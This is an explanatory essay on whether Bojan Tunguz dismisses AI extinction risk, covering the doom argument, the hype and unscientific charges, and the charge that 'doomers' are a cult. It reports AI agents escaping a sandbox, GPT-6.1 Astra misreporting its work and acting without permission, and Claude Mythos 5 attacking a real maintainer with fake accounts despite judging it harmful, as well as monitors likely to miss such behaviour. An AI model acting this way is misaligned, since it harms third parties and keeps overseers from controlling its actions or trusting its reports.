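# Bojan Tunguz on AI existential risk and the "doomers"

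## Who Bojan Tunguz is and what he has said about AI risk

Bojan Tunguz is a machine-learning practitioner, trained as a physicist, who comments on artificial intelligence on X and in a newsletter. He has been described as dismissing the idea that AI could end humanity and mocking the so-called doomers who believe it. That description is accurate only if what he has published supports it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many search results for his surname are about a different person, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz.

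Tunguz studied physics and applied physics at Stanford and earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Illinois, according to *Bojan Tunguz*, a biography by the chipmaker NVIDIA. He taught physics at several universities before giving up on an academic career, partly because jobs in theoretical physics are so hard to find, he told Pandey (2019) in *From Academia to Kaggle and H2O.ai*. He got into data science through Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests. Entrants train models on data the organisers release, and a leaderboard ranks the models by how well they predict answers the organisers have held back. Kaggle ranks its members in four categories (contests, datasets, code notebooks and forum posts), and Grandmaster is the top title in each. In 2018 Tunguz and his team won a contest on loan defaults that drew more than 7,000 teams. An undated interview in The Business of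 Business, an online magazine, later introduced him as the first person to reach the top ten in all four categories. He worked for the finance startups ZestFinance and Figure, then for the software company H2O.ai, then for NVIDIA. It is unclear when he left NVIDIA. The company still describes him as one of its modelers, while a booking agency's profile, AI Speakers Agency's *Bojan Tunguz*, calls him a former senior systems software engineer there, and neither gives a date.

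### The extinction argument and the word "doomer"

The argument that Tunguz supposedly waves away has four steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work.
2. That AI pursues goals of its own, which its makers did not intend.
3. Those goals conflict with human survival or with human control.
4. People fail to correct the AI in time.

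Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about it for decades and who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with his colleague Nate Soares in September 2025. In a blog post of the same name about a draft of the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises the fear as an AI that kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with". An AI could end up with such a goal because developers train it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A system can score well in training while having learned an aim somewhat different from the one they intended. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

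An AI system would not need malice to come into conflict with people. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy and more computers, and harder to reach if the system is shut down, so a capable system would have reasons to take resources and resist correction whatever its final goal. Nicholas Carlini wrote the essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. In it, he describes the believers' route to disaster as one where AI systems become superhuman at enough tasks that they end up in charge. In this account, that need not involve a single dramatic leap.

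This argument differs from ordinary worry about technology in claiming that people would fail to correct the AI in time. Engineers mostly learn from accidents, and after a bridge falls they build the next one better. Yudkowsky argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, his 2023 article for Time, that a failed first try with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. A critic who thinks dangerous systems will first fail in small, visible and survivable ways disputes this step, but can accept all the earlier ones.

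All four steps have to hold, so the chance of the outcome is the product of the chances of each step, given the ones before it. Someone who gives every step 90 percent arrives at about 66 percent. Someone who gives every step 50 percent arrives at about 6 percent, which is still alarming for an event that would kill everyone. Mild doubt about every step is therefore not enough to dismiss the conclusion. Someone who dismisses it has to think at least one step is very unlikely, or several are fairly unlikely, and should be able to say which.

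The four-step version is a reconstruction, and not everyone who fears AI would accept it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they can find "no standard argument to respond to" among people who work on AI safety. They choose Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as the closest to a standard one. The complaint is fair up to a point, and it applies to admirers of the argument as much as to its critics, since a good reply to Yudkowsky may not answer a more cautious version.

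"Doomer" is also used loosely. Strictly, it is a mostly mocking label for people who think AI may well cause human extinction, and Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient AI...*, used it that way when she reported that factions were forming in Silicon Valley. Their opponents, accelerationists, want AI developed faster and oppose slowing it for safety's sake. Carlini treats views on AI risk as a spectrum. At the accelerating end he puts people who reason that nothing bad has happened so far and that the models will make everyone rich and cure diseases. He finds this position common in the industry, especially among its venture capitalists.

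In practice, people also apply the label to anyone who urges caution. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *FLI open letter*, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The letter expresses hope for "a long AI summer" in which society enjoys the benefits of existing systems, and a person could sign it without accepting all four steps. Yudkowsky thought six months was not nearly enough. Calling both him and every signatory a doomer lumps together people who disagree about how likely the disaster is and what to do about it.

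Some of the people called doomers object to being grouped together. When *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, one commenter thought the article was very poor, partly because it referred to a single doomer movement. The list of signatories supports that objection.

People are still becoming doomers in the strict sense. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned on X that AI could end humanity, and he began a media tour the same day. Fortune (2026) attributed the post's reach partly to its timing, since it followed the news that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of the AI company Hugging Face. Someone mocking a "doomer" in 2026 might therefore mean Yudkowsky, a former insider such as Coxon, or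 a professor who once signed a letter asking for a six-month pause.

### His posts and articles

No dated post or article by Tunguz about human extinction from AI has come to light, whether dismissing the idea, mocking its believers or taking it seriously. This includes five occasions when he might have been expected to comment. The first was the pause letter, which drew a flurry of responses from every side, as Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many onlookers at first thought cautious directors were fighting a chief executive who wanted to move fast. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025. In *Pacing the Frontier*,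 an open letter from July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development.

Tunguz was commenting on AI more generally by December 2018, when Bhutani (2018), in *Interview with Kaggle GrandMaster*, asked him whether machine learning was overhyped. "Yes and no", Tunguz replied. He called the recent advances spectacular and expected them to continue, but thought that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, worked best on a tiny subset of machine learning problems. He said most companies had little idea what to do with it. He compared the moment to the internet in the 1990s, when ill-conceived ventures fed a bubble that burst, while internet use kept growing until it was everywhere. This was a view about business, four years before ChatGPT, and it would be a stretch to read it as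 a view about extinction, but it does show him separating the hype around a technology from whether the technology matters.

The same interview gives a reason for caution in treating Tunguz's quips as evidence of his views. Bhutani had noticed that Tunguz tweeted about a top leaderboard position as soon as a contest opened. Tunguz answered, "LOL, my tweets are usually just a joke," and explained that he and a few friends raced to get their names up first. He was talking about Kaggle in 2018, so the remark hardly covers everything he has posted since.

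In the 2019 interview with Pandey, he said that language problems were the closest to what "classical" AI was supposed to tackle, and that advanced machine-learning skills could have a huge impact on pure science. He did not raise risk. He comes closest to sounding worried in The Business of Business, during his time at NVIDIA. He recalled being on a team that finished third in a contest on detecting toxic comments, and thinking he was getting a good handle on language processing. He was then "downright floored" by transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. "The scary part", he said, was that the field was only scratching the surface and that "epochal developments" might arrive within a few years or much sooner.

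"Scary" in that passage refers to speed, and nothing around it concerns extinction. But the passage is somewhat relevant to the first step of the argument. Tunguz expected epochal advances in language AI before most of the public had heard of it, so he would have trouble dismissing the danger by saying that AI will never amount to much. He could still dismiss it for other reasons, and epochal progress is some way short of superintelligence.

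He also told the magazine that a data scientist should design experiments, spend a lot of time interpreting them, and treat options as having different probabilities, "not as discrete all-or-nothing alternatives". He said that being able to drop a favourite hypothesis quickly was one of the main keys to success in competitions. A person who prefers experiments would probably be impatient with an argument about extinction that involves machines that do not exist yet. But thinking in probabilities also means not treating an unproven danger as no danger. It is unclear which of these habits would influence Tunguz more.

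By 2025 Tunguz was writing a newsletter, and he published twelve articles between January and November. The first were about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek ("It really does feel like this is the real thing"). Later ones covered AI in humanities research, personal AI assistants, Apple's latest phones and NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer for AI work. None of the titles or subtitles mentions extinction or AI safety. In June he wrote about an OpenAI model's solution to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations. The subject is related to extinction, since some proposed solutions are that civilisations destroy themselves, but the title doesn't show which solution the model offered.

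Readers who already have an opinion of him could read too much into two of his subtitles. On 1 March 2025 he published an article titled "A Couple of Whirlwind Weeks in AI", with the subtitle "We be accelerating a wee bit more". "Accelerating" may be a playful reference to the accelerationists, but given the title, the plainer reading is that a lot had happened in two weeks. Neither reading has him opposing any safety measure. In November he subtitled an article on Harvard's marks "More pearl clutching about the 'grade inflation' and what to do about it", which mocks people who are alarmed about grades, not about AI.

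If Tunguz has joked about doomers, he most likely did so on X, and a partial look at his posts there cannot settle what he thinks. A news aggregator is a poor guide to anyone's account because it gathers posts around the stories of the day, so it would tend to miss replies to strangers, running jokes and long threads unrelated to a particular event. Even if 100 perfectly random posts contain no mention of a subject, the subject could still make up about 3 percent of everything the person posts, using the usual statistical bound at 95 percent confidence. For an account with 10,000 posts, that would be about 300 posts.

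There is also no basis for calling his view of extinction consistent since 2023. That would require dated statements from at least three different years that agree with one another. His closest to a steady theme is the speed of AI progress. In 2018 he told Bhutani that the field moved so fast he felt he had "a permanent case of whiplash", at NVIDIA he was floored by the pace, and in 2025 he described the weeks as a whirlwind. Doomers and accelerationists would both agree that AI is moving fast, so these remarks don't establish his view of extinction.

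## Whether fear of AI extinction is hype or unscientific

Tunguz has published no argument about extinction, so this section takes the case against the fear from critics who have. Some call the fear hype and others call it unscientific. These charges need separate answers because people's motives for making a claim don't determine whether it is true or supported by evidence.

### The hype charge

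People who call fear of AI extinction hype argue that AI companies gain when their products sound dangerous and issue warnings for that reason, so the warnings should not be believed.

Fear of AI could raise an AI company's valuation. A reader commenting on the essay by Barnett and colleagues relayed the argument that exaggerating AI's risks also exaggerates its capabilities, which makes the product look like a better investment. The reader added that warnings may be better advertising than optimism, because people distrust promises of utopia but take talk of risk as a sign of seriousness.

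The strongest current form of the charge is that AI companies could also gain from regulation that hurts their competitors. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for laws on the most advanced AI. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that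 businesses use.

The reasoning about fixed costs is sound. If an audit costs $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $4 million in revenue would spend half. Sacks's objection holds even if Amodei is completely sincere, because sincere people can propose rules that happen to favour them. VandeHei and Allen mention the reply that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails.

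But this is an objection to a plan, and it has little bearing on whether the danger is real. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks has a separate view of the danger, which would need its own evidence. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic".

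*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return, which amounts to a test of their sincerity. He also said product liability should discipline them, but liability is a poor remedy for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Anthropic has slowed down a little. Amodei wrote that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. It also already runs a 14-day version of the wait he wants in law, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A critic can fairly ask why it is 14 days and not 60. Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply, and a company that waits alone does give its rivals time.

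Agreement among the labs doesn't settle whether the fear is hype either. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs, which rarely agree on anything, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, even if it meant less growth. That is surprising if each lab wants to outsell the others, but less so if their leaders would all like a truce that newcomers have to respect.

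### People with less to gain

People who stand to gain nothing also warn about extinction from AI, so gain alone doesn't explain the warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, neither of whom runs a company that sells AI models, signed a statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. VandeHei and Allen also relay a colleague's report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Some want to stop training new ones entirely, which would be unlikely to raise the value of their employers.

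A critic would answer that people also warn for attention, grants and salaries. Readers of Barnett and colleagues' essay argued about this. One wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk was low. Another replied that a researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000 before equity, so an AI company could easily match what MIRI pays. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. The first change, in 2001, is hard to explain by money, because he told MIRI's main funder, who was paying for fast progress in AI, that alignment might be a problem.

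OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a different sort of evidence, because the company gave up a product. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal in September that the model was due out in October and was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it "didn’t quite meet the bar".

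A critic could fairly reply that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest sacrifice. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, and it planned to move on to still more capable models. The critic could also point out that an assistant that misreports its own work is a defective product, which a company might withdraw without considering extinction at all. The cancellation is evidence against the idea that labs only talk about safety, but it is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's managers believe AI could kill everyone.

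Anthropic's leaders warn about AI, yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the expected harm from its models' known misalignment is low. A critic could call the warning an advertisement for future models and the reassurance an advertisement for current ones. But if warnings, reassurances, releases and cancelled releases all count as marketing, the hype charge is itself unfalsifiable, because nothing a lab does could show that it is wrong.

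### What a motive can show

Even a proven motive for hype would not show that AI is safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is gravely dangerous, and that a company would issue a warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then no evidence either way, and they should stay at 10 percent. If the company would warn 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 45 percent of the time when it wasn't, they should move to about 18 percent. A strong motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. The motive also has no bearing on an experiment that other people can check.

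The same rule applies to the critics. Chip makers sell more chips when companies build more AI, and according to Parekh, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI. If Tunguz had dismissed the danger while at NVIDIA, his job there would be a reason to check his arguments, but not to reject them.

Matthew Barnett is a harder case, since his company, Mechanize, aims to automate all valuable work in the economy. One reader said this made the essay hard to read in good faith, but conceded that its arguments were reasonable. Barnett replied that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does from his, but that he had been expressing scepticism since at least 2023, before he planned to start the company. He thinks people's social circles influence them more than money does. Another reader objected that motivated reasoning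 is largely self-deception, so a person's memory of being sincere is weak evidence against it. That seems right, and it applies to everyone in the argument, which is a good reason to examine the essay's claims.

### Whether the argument can be tested

People were calling the fear unscientific before the current models existed. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, responded to the May 2023 statement in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and he compared the alarm to earlier panics about new technology. He also promised to talk to people who might explain the risk to him. He was candid about his doubts, but he didn't identify a step in the argument that fails.

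In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay from the same year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that extinction by a superintelligent AI is possible but call it extremely unlikely. Their main reason is that AI depends on people for power stations, chips, cables and data centres. They argue that an AI would have reason to dispose of people only after someone had automated that whole chain, and that people could intervene at each stage of the automation. They also take most AI researchers' continued work in the field as a sign that those researchers don't believe in the risk. That inference is weaker now that staff at the leading labs reportedly want to stop training new models. The argument about automation has held up better because people can observe each stage.

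Barnett and colleagues make the charge most fully, against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that today's training methods will produce AIs with preferences alien to ours. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about the weaker systems we already have, and they say Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. The book's appendix lists incidents including models that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that this behaviour is recognisably human, so it is better evidence of "human drives" than of alien ones.

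Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away contrary evidence. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots to seem friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about what is underneath. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are poisoned. People share food for many reasons, but without specific evidence, poisoning is not a plausible one.

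The essay's best technical point is its reply to an analogy between AI training and evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they ended up liking ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to miss its target in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution, and upbringing has fairly predictable results. This weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't show that training reliably produces the intended aims, which would have to be tested by experiment.

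Some of the replies also have merit. One reader thought the incidents in the appendix were weak but still meaningful evidence, and found some of the behaviour alien enough. Another agreed with the essay that human-like motives are a different premise from alien ones, but noted that powerful AI with dangerous human motives would be a problem in its own right, since the kind of motive would matter little to people who lost control of it. There is also a tension in the essay between treating peaceful chatbots as evidence against the theory and saying that the theory predicts nothing, because they can count against it only if it makes predictions and is therefore falsifiable.

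Separating the final claim from the steps that lead to it clears up much of the confusion. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" is falsifiable in principle, because it would be false if someone built one and people survived, but nobody can run that test safely. Survival wouldn't refute the milder claim that the chance of extinction is 20 percent, since one good outcome is compatible with that risk. But the steps are claims about AI systems and the people supervising them, and researchers can test weaker versions of those now. Useful tests are ones in which a well-aligned model and a badly aligned one would behave differently, which rules out ordinary friendly conversation.

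### A test from July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one such test by accident. It gave AI agents a hacking exercise, retrieving protected data from a simulated network, but left the open internet available and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across several models. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

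Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it might simply have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue while another program faked the internet's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

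After about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 insertions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they had answered, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people.

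This is direct and troubling evidence on whether AI systems keep to the limits their makers intend. A model that answers correctly about harm and then causes it anyway is close to what people who distrust friendly chatbots have warned about. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern motivated reasoning. In one example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Barnett and colleagues might fairly say that humans commonly rationalise too.

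The result still falls far short of what the extinction argument claims. Mythos 5 used forbidden means to pursue the task its testers had set, and there is no sign that it had a lasting goal of its own or wanted to avoid being shut down. An explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI conceding that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

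The result also does not mean that such conduct is common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models breaking into real systems and no others of similar or worse severity. That search did not include AISI's runs. The rates of nine runs in 43 and four transcripts in 481 million are not directly comparable, because in most of the 481 million the model presumably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone.

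The evidence is mixed on whether people would correct a dangerous AI in time. AISI noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Barnett and colleagues expect safety to improve through survivable failures like this one, and they cite how much more controllable models became from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and less honest than its predecessor, although OpenAI caught the problem before release. Monitoring may also get harder. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed behaviour like Mythos 5's, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in their replay of the incident, but they think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

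### The numbers a dismissal needs

The four steps help identify which probabilities a critic has to defend, though they don't establish the probability of extinction. If each step has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 6.25 percent. At 10 percent each, it is 0.01 percent, or one in 10,000.

Someone who calls the fear baseless presumably means the risk is lower than 6.25 percent, the chance of getting four heads in a row. Even a one in 10,000 chance of everyone dying is uncomfortable, because with eight billion people alive it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. To get down to one in a million, a critic would have to put each of the four steps at about 3 percent, or put three of them at 50 percent and the remaining one at about one in 125,000. The second option would take a very good argument.

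New evidence changes these figures less than either side might expect. A sceptic who starts at 10 percent for every step gets a total of one in 10,000. If, after reading about Mythos 5, the sceptic raises the chance that a superintelligent AI would pursue unintended goals to 50 percent, the total rises to one in 2,000.

It is easy to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. People would very probably manage to correct a misbehaving chatbot today, but the last step concerns a superintelligence already in conflict with them, and the chance of failure there could be far higher. It is also easy to mistake the product of these probabilities for the whole risk, when it covers only one route to disaster. A critic can make that product look as small as they like by dividing the route into more steps.

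Richards and colleagues object that fear of extinction works like Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a minute probability decisive. This is a fair objection to someone who multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by an infinite loss, but it doesn't apply to someone who believes the probability is 6 percent, because they can justify worrying without assuming the loss is infinite.

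## Whether "doomers" are a cult, and what ridicule can show

Some critics call the people who fear that AI will cause human extinction a cult. A cult could still be right about AI, so the charge doesn't settle whether the danger is real. If the charge is true, though, the believers' agreement is weaker evidence. Agreement among 100 people would be substantial evidence if each had worked out the risk independently, but little more than one opinion if 99 of them had copied the hundredth.

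The word "cult" is only an insult unless it refers to features an outsider can check. Four are useful here: members defer to a leader on questions they could examine themselves, use a private vocabulary, punish or shun people who disagree, and set a new date when a prophecy fails, without losing confidence.

### Who makes the charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that California is famous for its thousands of cults, and that "AI risk" had become one, attracting fringe characters, some real industry experts and wealthy donors. He then inserted AI into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform the world and reward the devout. In his version, the arrival of AI was the upheaval, only bans and airstrikes could change its course, and the believers'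 reward was to be proved right. He concluded that cults are fun to hear about but that their extreme beliefs should not determine laws.

The writer Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay that shouting "cult" does not answer whether it will. This is a little harsh, since Andreessen did argue that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. But his argument is weak, because the extinction argument requires only the kind of goal a chess program has when it works reliably towards checkmate, and a chess program isn't alive either.

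People who now make the cult accusation disagree about who is in the cult. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, applies the term to the billionaires racing to build superintelligence, with Elon Musk as the main example. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, applies it to the rationalists, an online and Bay Area community devoted to clearer thinking, whose members include many of the people most worried about AI. Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, calls everyone else in AI safety a smokescreen for that community. Gyges's version depends on claims about people's private lives, which have no bearing on what AI will do.

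Others allege organised influence, which is different from being a cult. Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that David Sacks has blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) describes Coxon as a long-time doomer whose resignation from Anthropic was part of a media strategy by "an organized ideological group", though he grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Campaigners of every kind plan their publicity, so even proof of such a strategy would be weak evidence about how the group forms its beliefs.

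### Yudkowsky and his Time article

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the usual target, partly because he did so much to develop and spread the argument. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, credits Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, *The Sequences*, with drawing the community together. Yudkowsky also wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, which Duncan calls a recruiting pipeline. He holds an extreme version of the view, believing that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Jacobs thought Yudkowsky was about as extreme as a critic of AI can be, and complained that Andreessen treated him as typical.

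The main evidence is his March 2023 article for Time, in which he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computer farms, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. He might have made an exception for AIs that only solve problems in biology and never learn from internet text, but he was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

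The passage on force concerns countries outside the agreement. If one of them built a large computing cluster, he wrote, the agreement's members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to put preventing extinction from AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

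Andreessen wrongly described this as "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky proposed conventional airstrikes and accepted a risk that they would lead to nuclear war. Andreessen also wrote that the doomers were already calling for physical violence, which is accurate about force used by governments but would mislead a reader who pictured attacks by individuals.

The accurate version is still drastic, since bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. Whether it is irrational depends on the probability of extinction. Someone who is nearly certain that a training run would kill eight billion people might reasonably prefer a smaller chance of nuclear war. When readers discussed the article on LessWrong, one who put the risk at about 1 percent said most people would agree that the proposals were deranged if the risk were that low. Another replied that 1 percent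 of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. Both could be right, because a 1 percent risk could justify research without justifying an act that might start a war.

### How well the four features fit

There is real deference to Yudkowsky. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, wrote a post questioning it. The member based this partly on the reaction to "Death with Dignity", an essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as nearly certain. The essay caused a stir although it contained no significant new arguments, and the member could not imagine it having that effect under another name. The member argued that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers.

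But the people who worry about AI don't share his estimate, while a prophet's followers presumably would. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023) put the chance of doom at about 5 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and the company had no plan yet. Yet Hubinger's own estimate was only somewhat above 10 percent within a decade. By 2025, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, put the chance above 50 percent.

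Worry also extends well beyond the rationalists. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. Some may have absorbed Yudkowsky's arguments secondhand, so their answers aren't fully independent of his, but it would be odd to call more than half of a large, mostly academic sample his followers.

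The private vocabulary is easy to confirm. Pope cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop an internal language, which sceptical outsiders don't bother to learn. The outsiders then attack the belief's general plausibility rather than the specific arguments. But particle physicists and bridge players have private vocabularies too, and the doomers' argument can be stated in plain English, which makes their vocabulary weaker evidence of a cult.

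The broad community handles dissent fairly well, and its argument over the Effective Altruism Forum post looks like an ordinary academic quarrel. One reader voted the post down and called one of its conclusions "transparently false", but recommended a list by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, of his specific disagreements with Yudkowsky. After the discussion, the post's author conceded that its main claim needed more support and that one of its examples might need to be removed.

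"Cult" may be a fair word for some small groups around the rationalists. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, including two that came to believe they were interacting with demons. Duncan describes psychological workshops that former participants call coercive, and a splinter sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. But the word doesn't fit most rationalists, let alone a professor who answered a survey.

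Duncan also describes a ceremony that could pass for a religious one. In December 2025 nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for the Secular Solstice, with a 28-person choir and chandeliers that dimmed one by one. At the darkest point Arnold told the room, "I don’t think we’re gonna make it". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* answers such comparisons by arguing that it is natural for atheists to look for meaning in improving this world, and that they have long done so. That seems right, although mourning together may make it harder for a community to change its mind.

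Yudkowsky's record of predictions is the most awkward point for him. As a young man he thought nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The Effective Altruism Forum member found this strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present warning and saw a bias towards dramatic, overconfident forecasts, but admitted cherry-picking the examples. The reader who had downvoted the post replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground.

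That reply is a better defense of his originality than of his near-certainty, because a person can be first to see a danger and still exaggerate it. But a failed forecast about nanotechnology is not quite the same as a prophecy moved to a later date, since his warning in Time concerned a different technology and set no date. That warning was conditional on someone building superhuman AI, so it has not failed, though the lack of a date also makes it harder to check. Coxon did give a date, writing that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If, in 2031, the same people name a later year just as confidently, the cult charge will be stronger.

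A list of failed predictions of human extinction is a poor guide to whether the next warning is true. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, so any list of past extinction predictions consists entirely of failures, however dangerous the world has been. Such a list can still show that a particular forecaster is overconfident.

### What ridicule can do

Much of the cult talk is mockery, and there is a reasonable case for mockery. An absurd claim can take a minute to make and a day to refute, and nobody is obliged to refute every one. Jokes can also undermine authority that people haven't earned, such as when a blogger's influence is treated as a qualification to write safety law.

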